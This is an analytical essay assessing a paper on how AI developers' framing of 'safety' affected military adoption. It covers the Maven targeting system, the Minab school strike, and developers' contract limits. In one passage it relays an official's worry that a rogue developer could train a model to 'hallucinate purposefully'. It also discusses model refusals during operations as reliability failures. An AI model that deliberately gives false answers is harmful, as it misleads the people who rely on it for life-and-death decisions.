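Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers present test results, such as those on biological weapons, as "safety", and that this has helped militaries adopt AI that would fail the checks they apply to other equipment.

The paper makes several complaints at once, but its main argument has five steps:

1. Defense systems have to meet established risk thresholds.
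2. AI developers replaced the established meaning of "safety" with alignment (whether a model pursues the goals people intend) and dangerous capabilities.
3. Work on alignment and dangerous capabilities does not examine the hazards of using a model in war.
4. To the officials who must accept the risk, this work looks like compliance with the older standards. Or it makes safety sound so speculative that politicians can easily dismiss it.
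5. Militaries therefore adopt unproven AI systems at a lower standard.

Khlaaf and Myers West add that developers promote the idea of an arms race with China, which makes delay seem more dangerous than a faulty system. They also invoke Starr's view that technologists should measure risk and let others decide how much to accept. They expect the damage to spread because military and civilian standards influence each other. A low bar for targeting software could become the precedent for AI in policing or the power grid.

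### Is there an established threshold to meet?

The argument's first step is more accurate about procedure than about numerical limits, because the US military's system-safety standard prescribes how to handle hazards but sets no maximum risk.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in 2024 tests, Maven, the Department of Defense's AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Both scores fall below the 90% required by even the lowest safety integrity level, but those levels apply to protective functions such as an emergency shut-off. System-safety engineers would instead check whether anyone had recorded "misidentifies an object" as a hazard, traced what could follow from it and accepted the remaining risk. An official who skips those steps lowers the bar for military use even if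 no numerical requirement changes.

Khlaaf and Myers West also overstate how orderly the past was. They write that broad democratic deliberation produced most American safety thresholds, even during the Cold War. They are right that an arms race didn't prevent such work. Starr, who made the case for thresholds, had worked on the Manhattan Project and thought President Truman was right to use atomic weapons against Japan. But the military standard dates from 1969 and the nuclear commission's policy on safety goals from 1986, so the country went through much of its arms race with the Soviet Union without either.

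### Did developers replace the meaning?

The second step of the argument is historically doubtful. The use of "AI safety" to refer to catastrophic risk is about as old as the phrase itself, so developers can't have taken the phrase from engineers, who had never clearly established it as their own term.

Khlaaf and Myers West could make the weaker claim that developers brought a word with its own history into a field where "safety" already meant something else. That claim is enough for the rest of the argument, because an officer could misunderstand a developer's "safety evaluation" even if nobody had redefined the word.

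The original claim is stronger for technical terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", which had settled meanings in engineering and computer security before AI companies adopted them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that "safety case" is especially misleading in defense, where it implies that a system follows military standards. Google DeepMind has since brought its definition close to the engineering one, which suggests that at least some of the misuse was carelessness that could be corrected.

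### What the frameworks leave out

The third step is less open to dispute. Alignment concerns a system's aims, while a hazard analysis also covers what happens when a system with the right aims makes a mistake. A targeting aid could be perfectly aligned with the wishes of the officers using it and still mistranslate a dialect it has rarely processed.

A developer could reply that it never claimed its framework certified a model for war. That is true, but a developer who says this accepts the third step of the argument. The reply is an objection only to the fourth step, because a company that doesn't claim to have checked something hasn't obviously misled anyone about it.

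Khlaaf and Myers West weaken their case when they call the dangers in these frameworks speculative. Khlaaf made a similar point in November 2026 as one of ten experts WIRED surveyed on AI safety. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf distinguished real concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to risk assessment as an existing field with rigorous methods. The argument about military use doesn't depend on dismissing extinction risk, because a developer could be right about pandemics and still sell an army a model that misreads satellite photographs.

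### Reassured officials and dismissive politicians

The fourth step contains two claims that predict opposite behavior. Officials will cite developers' safety work when they approve a system if that work looks like compliance, but they will dismiss it if it makes safety look silly. Different officials could react in different ways, but evidence for one reaction doesn't support the other.

Khlaaf and Myers West write that the borrowed terms "can mislead" duty holders, the defense term for people responsible for managing risk, but they don't name anyone who was misled. They quote one duty holder who was not misled, the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun. In 2023 she warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

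Another objection is that the military has its own duty to test what it buys, whatever the seller calls its own tests. This objection was strong in 2025 but is weaker now, because the department has lost many of the people who would do the testing. Kane and Chaudhry describe a "rent-a-bench" model in which the department relies on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning its methods and equipment. This is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West feared, with the seller's tests replacing the buyer's. But Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to shortages of staff, computing power and test methods, not to confusion about the word "safety". Officials without testers will probably use the vendor's figures whatever the tests are called.

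The evidence that officials dismiss developers' safeguards is stronger. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Anthropic insisted on limits on the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 then required the department to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders* (Puri, 2026) reports on a document released under the Freedom of Information Act that describes OpenAI models with minimal refusal rates. OpenAI and officials dispute whether that wording reached the final contract.

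In these cases, though, officials objected to refusals and limits on use, not hazard analysis. The fourth step of the argument holds only if their impatience with chatbot refusals extends to engineers who ask how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Vance's "hand-wringing"

Khlaaf and Myers West think a February 2025 speech by Vice President J.D. Vance shows this happening. Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, starting with "reliable power plants". They find this ironic because safety engineering helps make power plants reliable. In their view, a politician could contrast safety with reliable power plants only because talk of alignment and speculative capabilities had separated the word "safety" from its older meaning.

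Vance's remark is good evidence that the two meanings had become separate. He used "safety" for something that worried people talk about, while describing what a power plant should be as "reliable." Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the same month, so the word was evidently losing favor with more than one government.

The remark is much weaker evidence that the new meaning *caused* the dismissal. Politicians who dislike regulation have also complained about safety rules in mines and factories, where nobody had redefined "safety". Vance might have said much the same if "AI safety" had meant crash tests for self-driving cars. To tell whether he was reacting to the new meaning or to regulation in general, a historian would want drafts of the speech, or other speeches in which Vance defended the older kind of safety while attacking the newer kind.

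The contrast is also less absurd than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Reliability and safety are different properties, so asking for a reliable power plant is not the same as asking for a safe one. Vance was talking about the AI industry and its regulation, so the claim that his speech lowered the standard for a particular weapon would need separate evidence.

### Task Force Lima

Task Force Lima is a more direct example because it belonged to the Department of Defense. The department created it in 2023 to study how to evaluate and use generative AI, and within months it was looking at more than 180 possible uses. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that it evaluated capabilities, much as AI companies do, instead of starting from the military's own safety practice. It finished in December 2024, and the department followed it with an Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell meant for "rapid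 user-centric experimentation". When Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, few details were public about how the cell would test systems.

They argue that ordinary military standards would easily have revealed the risks, including supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a commercial model or its training data before it reaches the military. The criticism seems fair for any use the task force was ready to recommend, but less fair for an early survey. A hazard analysis needs a particular system in a particular setting, and a team with 180 candidate uses has to find out roughly what the technology can do before it knows which analyses to carry out.

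The task force's methods may have resembled the AI companies' because both were examining a general-purpose tool, and so both began by asking what it could do. The companies could also have influenced the task force directly. Khlaaf and Myers West say that military initiatives put AI technologists in a position to shape the evaluation frameworks, and the US AI Safety Institute set up a joint government task force on models' national-security capabilities in November 2024. Documents showing that Lima's staff copied a company's framework, or dropped a hazard analysis because of one, would confirm direct influence. Without them, the evidence from Lima establishes that the military's methods resembled the developers', but not that one caused the other.

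### The January 2026 strategy as a rival explanation

The fifth step says that militaries adopt unproven systems *because of* the earlier steps. Much of the haste since 2025 has simpler explanations.

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" fighting organization, and three days later he launched an AI Acceleration Strategy. The strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them.

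Supporters and critics describe these powers in similar terms. The Hudson Institute, a think tank that welcomes the strategy, blames delay on thousands of internal rules and says the board will meet monthly to hear what is holding people up. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* warns that officials can now bypass testing bottlenecks. According to The Nation (2026), the official justification is that the United States must keep its technological lead over China. None of these reasons depends on a change in the meaning of "safety".

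According to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 law article, the strategy labels test and evaluation a "blocker", along with contracting processes and the authorizations that software needs before it can run on a military network. The department was therefore dismissing testing openly, without renaming it. The article also finds that the strategy redefined "Responsible AI", departing from an earlier approach that checked a system throughout its life. In this case, the customer, not the developers, changed a safety term in a way that eases adoption.

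The department has also reduced testing oversight for other weapons. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent operational test office roughly in half, allowing seven days for the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" as a result. The finding concerned weapon systems in general, and the vocabulary of AI companies is unlikely to be the reason a missile would get less testing.

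AI does create particular problems for testers. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that continuous updates are straining military test methods designed for hardware that stays the same. Kane and Chaudhry say a single network authorization takes 12 to 18 months, while some models change every few weeks. A tester on the old schedule may therefore approve a model that its developer has already replaced. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks to adoption. An official who understands the issues can still want a shortcut because of these delays.

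Militaries also trusted automated systems too much before frontier companies began selling to them, and without a frontier safety framework to reassure them. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Patriot had a narrow purpose and had been tested for decades. They also cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

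Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the race with China is part of their argument, not a rival to it, because developers have encouraged the race. Dario Amodei, for example, co-wrote a newspaper article in January 2025 on how President Trump could keep America's AI advantage. This answer is reasonable, but it would mean that the race is causing the haste and that the new meaning of "safety" explains little of it. Defense thinkers also feared early on that China might overtake the US military in AI. The paper that Khlaaf and Myers West cite for this fear dates from 2019, four years before Anthropic adopted the first frontier framework.

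The fifth step's other claim, that the department is adopting systems it hasn't proved, has much better support. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and that nobody can say how many of the system's identifications in that campaign were correct. Intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. A hundred reviewers working on nothing else would have six minutes for each decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, recounts a reported close call in which the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. That account relies on a source who spoke to CNN, so it deserves some caution, but a hazard analysis should look for this kind of error.

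### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Starr saw technical experts in decision-making posts as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West apply this idea to AI developers, who in their view have begun to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

Starr's career suggests a less strict rule. Starr proposed specific limits for nuclear power, and other people argued about them and chose different ones. A technologist can recommend a threshold without usurping anyone's authority if someone else is free to reject it. A frontier framework breaks this rule more clearly than a military contract does, because a company's executives approve their own thresholds, while a defense official formally accepts the risk of a weapon.

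But formal acceptance may mean little if the official sees only what the developer measured. If a vendor reports only a targeting aid's average accuracy, an official can't knowingly accept the higher risk to a district whose dialect the aid handles badly. A developer could therefore influence the decision even if it claims no right to make it.

By 2026 the department was insisting on its own authority. Its strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use", which, according to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. In principle, this is the division of labor Starr wanted, but it depends on someone measuring the risk, and the department has too few people to do that.

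Anthropic's limits on military use raise the same question, because a private company was deciding what the military could do. Kane and Chaudhry consider it problematic to delegate such choices to companies, but add that the department's poor testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. A supplier that refuses a use doesn't obviously violate Starr's principle. A valve maker that won't sell a valve for use with chlorine is making a judgment about its product, not telling the public how much chlorine to tolerate. Still, neither the company nor the department offered the public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for.

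### Three versions of the charge

The charge of safety revisionism can mean that developers redefined safety to win defense work, that the redefinition lowered military standards whatever they intended, or that it left a gap which others used. Khlaaf and Myers West shift between these claims. They describe safety principles as being weakened "purposely or inadvertently", but elsewhere they write of terminology "intended to signal compliance". In its summary of the paper, the AI Now Institute is more definite about the effect, saying that today's AI safety efforts are weakening established protocols.

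Proof that companies planned their definition of safety to suit defense customers would have to come mainly from inside the companies, such as emails in which executives discuss that choice or testimony from someone who was there. Khlaaf and Myers West offer no such evidence. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and announced a partnership with the defense contractor Palantir in 2024, but that sequence is as consistent with ordinary business growth as with a plan. The document about OpenAI's refusal rates is at most evidence of what the customer wanted. A company that designed its idea of safety to please the military would also be very unlikely to let itself be declared a supply chain risk over two limits on use, as Anthropic did.

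In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against related accusations that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or get regulators to shut out competitors. Alexander points out that the leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had companies, and that many researchers outside the companies share the concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or higher. This makes it likely that the concern is sincere, but a company with sincere fears could still have later found its safety reputation useful in selling its products.

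The argument lacks evidence of a decision that came out differently because the meaning of "AI safety" changed. An approval memo that cited a developer's framework in place of a hazard analysis would be close to proof. The redefinition would also be a plausible cause if language models received lighter testing than older image-recognition software under the same rules and with the same staff, and officials gave the developers' safety work as their reason. Vance's remark and Task Force Lima fall far short of this standard, and the shortage of testers is a simpler explanation for the use of vendor benchmarks.

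The lack of a public memo of this kind is only weak evidence that none exists because, as Khlaaf and Myers West point out, companies keep secret how they build their models and militaries classify how they use them. The effect may be real, but nobody can check the claim, so it shouldn't carry much weight in either direction.

The version of the argument that claims a gap in coverage has the most support, because it requires only that developers left military reliability out of their safety policies and that nobody else covered it. Developers did leave it out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a GAO finding that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. The June memorandum made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable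 and controllable, one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum named no office to provide it and directed no money to it. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, and by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

The government created most of this gap, so developers deserve only part of the blame. If Anthropic had published error rates for object recognition and Arabic translation alongside its biological tests, officials could have consulted them, and outsiders could have questioned any decision to ignore them. But a department that can waive its own testing rules could also have disregarded a vendor's figures. Developers' narrow definition of safety probably made the gap a little wider and harder to see.

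Khlaaf's own statement on Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 negotiations with the department fits this version best. Khlaaf calls Anthropic's position "safety theater" and says the argument over human oversight and company limits hides the main problem, which is inaccurate models. If Anthropic thinks its models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, Khlaaf argues, they are also too unreliable for decision support, because automation bias affects the person reviewing their output. That conclusion follows only if the reviewer catches almost no errors. An officer who catches half of them halves the number that get through, though the system may still not be safe enough.

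Khlaaf also says that generative AI is often only 50% accurate. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Neither figure is an error rate for picking targets, which would have to be measured on the task itself.

Failures may also originate outside the model. During the Iran campaign, a US strike on a school killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. A test of the model alone would not have found those faults, but a hazard analysis of the whole targeting system might have.

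Khlaaf and Myers West blame organizations focused on "AI safety", as well as the companies, for the lower standards. Yet Chaudhry, who works at the Future of Life Institute, best known for warning about existential risk, calls for much of the testing that Khlaaf wants. Kane and Chaudhry propose that independent centers test target recognition on classified data, repeat adversarial tests for every new version of a model, and measure how carefully operators check the model's output at the speed of a real campaign. They would compare the results with those of human analysts, a standard that Khlaaf and Myers West reject.

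## What developers have said about reliability in military work

Developers leave military reliability out of their frontier frameworks, but they have discussed it in their dealings with the Department of Defense. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement in the decision, partly because it considered the models not reliable enough. OpenAI and Google have said more about which uses they allow than about how often their models are wrong, and none of the three companies gave an error rate with its position.

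Much of this record comes from a single contract dispute. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the military's classified networks. It announced a partnership with Palantir in November 2024 to gain that access, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Early in 2026, it sought to extend the work across its classified networks for any lawful use, and the companies had to decide which limits to insist on.

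Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI described its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms became public through the press. A Fudan University commentary repeats them from an April Reuters report, which cited The Information. Two other statements cover military uses outside the contracts. Anthropic has published research on AI and conventional weapons, and *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports remarks by Sarah Yager, who took that job in June.

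| Statement | Harm it names | Terms it uses | Measured standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, public statement, February 2026 | Unreliable autonomous weapons that endanger troops and civilians; mass surveillance of Americans | Reliability and safety for weapons, values and law for surveillance | None |
| OpenAI, web page on its contract, February and March 2026 | Domestic surveillance, AI that directs autonomous weapons, high-stakes automated decisions | "Red lines", guardrails and law | Realistic testing under a department directive, with no pass mark |
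| Google, classified agreement, April 2026 | Domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons without appropriate human control | Lawful use | None reported |
| Anthropic, research on conventional weapons | People misusing models for surveillance and weapons work | Misuse and capability | Tests of what models can do, not of errors in service |
| Yager of OpenAI, conference remarks, October 2026 | AI in targeting and autonomous weapons | Human rights and the laws of war | None reported |

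### Anthropic's statement of February 26

Amodei writes that the department uses Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He accepts that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. But Anthropic's contracts had never included two uses, and the company would not add them.

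One of Amodei's objections is to mass surveillance of Americans, which he considers incompatible with democratic values. Under current law, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This objection doesn't depend on reliability, since a surveillance system that never made a mistake would probably be worse.

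Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. He doesn't oppose them in principle and thinks they may prove critical to national defense, but he writes that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic will not knowingly supply a product that puts warfighters and civilians at risk. It had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Amodei's separate argument, about oversight, is that these weapons can't exercise the judgment of trained troops and would need guardrails that don't yet exist.

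The department had said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a supply chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He calls the last two threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic kept both limits and offered to help the department switch smoothly to another supplier.

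Amodei's statement is direct evidence against the claim that developers treat military reliability as separate from safety. He withholds the product partly because a malfunctioning machine could injure or kill people, which is the kind of harm safety engineers try to prevent. He also describes the excluded uses as partly beyond what current technology can "safely and reliably do". Anthropic stood to lose a large customer over this position, so it is hard to dismiss as rhetoric.

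The statement, however, discusses reliability only for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and lists intelligence analysis and operational planning as work Claude already does. He doesn't say how reliable Claude is at either task. If an analyst asks Claude to summarize a hundred intercepted messages before a strike, Claude is serving as a decision-support system, and the statement doesn't restrict that use.

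Amodei's statement that the models are "not reliable enough" implies that some level of reliability would be enough, but he doesn't state that level, the models' current performance, or the test that would measure it. Two engineers could both agree with the statement while accepting error rates that differ a thousandfold. A joint research program would have been a natural place to set the threshold.

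And the objection appears in a statement about a contract. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no matching requirement.

*Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026), written with a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that red lines like these "set a remarkably low bar". It also argues that the focus on weapons without any human involvement diverts attention from the tools companies are helping to build now, which help people select, identify, prioritize and validate targets. The first criticism seems right, but the second is harder to judge, because Amodei's statement openly lists the military work Claude does, and the department's demand for unrestricted use made the two exceptions the subject of the argument.

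### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27 and published an account the next day. It thinks the contract has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system. To enforce them, it runs the models only on cloud servers, keeps control of its safety stack, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the department. It can also end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

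These safeguards mostly control what the department can ask a model to do. A classifier might recognize a request to steer a drone into a vehicle, but it would not stop an ordinary phone call summary that gives the wrong street. Even if OpenAI's claim about guardrails is true, it is therefore little indication of how often its models mislead analysts.

The contract's clause on weapons is also narrower than the red line. It bars the department from using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the terms. It adds that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That is a good argument for a drone that has lost its radio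 link, but a weaker one for a drone that can still send images to a distant server.

The contract contains one requirement that a system-safety engineer would recognize. It cites Directive 3000.09 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment, to ensure that they perform as intended in realistic environments. This is closer to the older meaning of safety than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the duty comes from the department's own rules, and the passage sets no acceptable failure rate. The passage also leaves the testing largely to the department, which has cut its testing staff. A chatbot that summarizes reports for an analyst may not count as a semi-autonomous system, in which case the requirement would not cover it.

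Yager's work at OpenAI concerns how models respond to the laws of war. She brought in international experts from outside the company to prompt the models about "really high stakes engagements", and engineers adjusted the models based on the answers. Yager said nobody had done this before. The check is useful, but Forlini reports no scores from it. A model that correctly explains that the Geneva Conventions protect schools could still fail to recognize that a building is a school.

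Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for bringing AI to the battlefield, but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon reportedly permits "any lawful government purpose", with additional wording that the department should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Like OpenAI's terms, the reported terms concern permission and law. According to the commentary from Fudan University, the military's use of several suppliers at once makes it harder for any one of them to enforce its own policies.

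### When the safeguard is the malfunction

The department's worry about reliability was almost the opposite of Anthropic's. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described it on a podcast in March. After the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic calls the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen in the next such fight if the software went down, or if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", and left American forces at risk.

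Michael has a point under the engineering definition of reliability. If the department specifies that a model must answer lawful requests during an operation, a model that refuses one has failed. Whether the failure is dangerous depends on what the user is doing. A planner who gets a refusal a week before a raid can use another tool, but a helicopter crew that needs a safe route out of an ambush may not have time to switch.

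But users notice a refusal immediately, while a fluent wrong answer can pass through several people before anyone notices the failure, if anyone does. Engineers doing a hazard analysis would list both failures, rate each by its likely consequences, and check whether reducing one increases the other. In Ma's account, Michael raised false answers only as a form of sabotage, in which a rogue developer trains a model to "hallucinate purposefully", but models also make things up when nobody has tampered with them.

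Michael's remedy was several suppliers on identical terms. "I need redundancy," he said. Redundancy helps if one company withdraws its model or one model refuses a request, but it helps much less against mistakes that the models share. For example, four models could read the same outdated file and all correctly report that it lists a school as a naval building.

The department's interest in refusals also appears in a contract document, which The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes in more detail than earlier reports did. Under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", the document defines mission models as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the text was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that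 the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The department has since said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The corresponding part of the February 27 contract is entirely redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes requirements for accuracy. The document is reasonable evidence that someone in the department wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't show that the department ignored accuracy.

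### Maven and the Iran war

The war with Iran began on February 28, two days after Amodei's statement. The military was still using Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

Maven collects data from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) and shows them on one map. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the strike from the same screen. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

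CSIS estimates that the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was about ten times what had been possible before Maven. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgment. Its most striking evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison shows a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't measure how many targets were correctly identified.

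Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed:

- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes Claude as having suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
- The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Claude as scanning and summarizing documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them.

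In each version, Claude is part of the targeting process and a person can still make the final decision. None of the developers' red lines clearly covers that arrangement.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 156 people, 120 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

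The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays its findings. By 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, which continued to list the building as a military site.

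The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and the imagery they used was seven years old. The military has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

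Two other safeguards had weakened. According to Bloomberg's investigation, the department had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

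Suppose Maven worked exactly as Palantir specified. It took a record from the database and showed it on the map with the others. The record was wrong about the building, which was a school, but the software handled the record correctly. No component failed, just as none failed in the English reactor when its computer froze the controls as instructed. The strike would still be a system-safety failure, because the system includes the database, the analyst's tool, the reviewers and the time they had, which together made the school a target.

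The hazard is that the database lists a building whose use has changed. A team running a hazard and operability study would probably find it by applying the prompt word "late" to updates. Under the military's own standard, the first choice would then be a design change, such as connecting the analyst's tool to the database or blocking any fixed target that has no recent imagery. The next choice would be an automatic warning about old imagery, and the last would be relying on a hurried reviewer to question whether the picture was out of date.

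Such a hazard becomes more urgent as the pace of strikes increases. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 in 2,000 fixed targets had become a civilian building without anyone updating the record. A force striking 100 targets a day would hit one of these buildings about every 20 days. At 1,000 a day, it would hit one about every two days and have less time to learn from each mistake before making the next.

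Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may accurately describe its contract. But if some users thought Maven would catch old data and Palantir thought that was the users' job, neither took responsibility for the check. Such gaps are why the military standard calls for analysts to examine the interfaces between software and people. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This suggests that software could have performed the check, though adding the function after an accident isn't an admission of fault.

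### How far was AI to blame?

Albergotti reported in March that human analysts were responsible. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign said that the compound was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that the analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target.

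Bloomberg later gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. People could have created the bad record and failed to correct it, and Maven could then have passed it on so quickly that nobody checked it again. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, which is consistent with both accounts.

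The United States has published no official finding that settles the question. Associated Press (2026) reported in early July, more than 120 days after the strike on a school in Iran, that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the Pentagon's findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it by November 26. A United Nations mission has reported 157 deaths and grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but this legal conclusion doesn't establish what the software did.

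Anthropic may not know what part, if any, Claude played. It doesn't run Maven, and after the raid in Venezuela it asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. In its February statement, Anthropic promised not to *knowingly* supply a product that puts people at risk. But manufacturers normally learn how reliable their products are partly from reports of failures in use. If Anthropic doesn't get such reports from the military, it could keep its promise and still not find out that Claude is making dangerous mistakes.

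Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts more of the responsibility on militaries. He told O'Connor that they rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't provide them. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The close call with the Chinese ship was less deadly, but it is a clearer example of a language model's error. According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an intelligence report that circulated through the US military in the spring claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) says that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess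 intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned boarding.

In this case, human checks caught the error just in time, after an analyst, and presumably several officers, had accepted the report. The chatbot only summarized and assessed information, without directing a weapon or making an automated decision, so this use would have complied with Anthropic's limits and all three of OpenAI's. Even so, the incident came close to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

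### The Vals AI tests

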